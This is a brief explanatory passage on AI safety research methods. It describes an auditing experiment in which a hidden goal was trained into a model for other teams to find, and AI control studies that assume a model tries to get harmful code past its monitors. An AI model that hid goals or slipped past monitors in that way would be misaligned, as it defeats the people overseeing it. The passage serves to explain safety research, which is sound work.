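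Researchers can also make experiments more like the situation they fear. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, one team trained a hidden goal into a model and four others tried to discover it. The three that had access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. In research on *AI control*, which Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues introduced in 2023, experimenters assume that a model is trying to get harmful code past its monitors, have an opposing team work out the best attack, and measure how often it succeeds. Researchers can test elegant and inelegant safety methods in the same way. But the opposing team consists of people and current models, so a stronger system might find an attack that none of them thought of.
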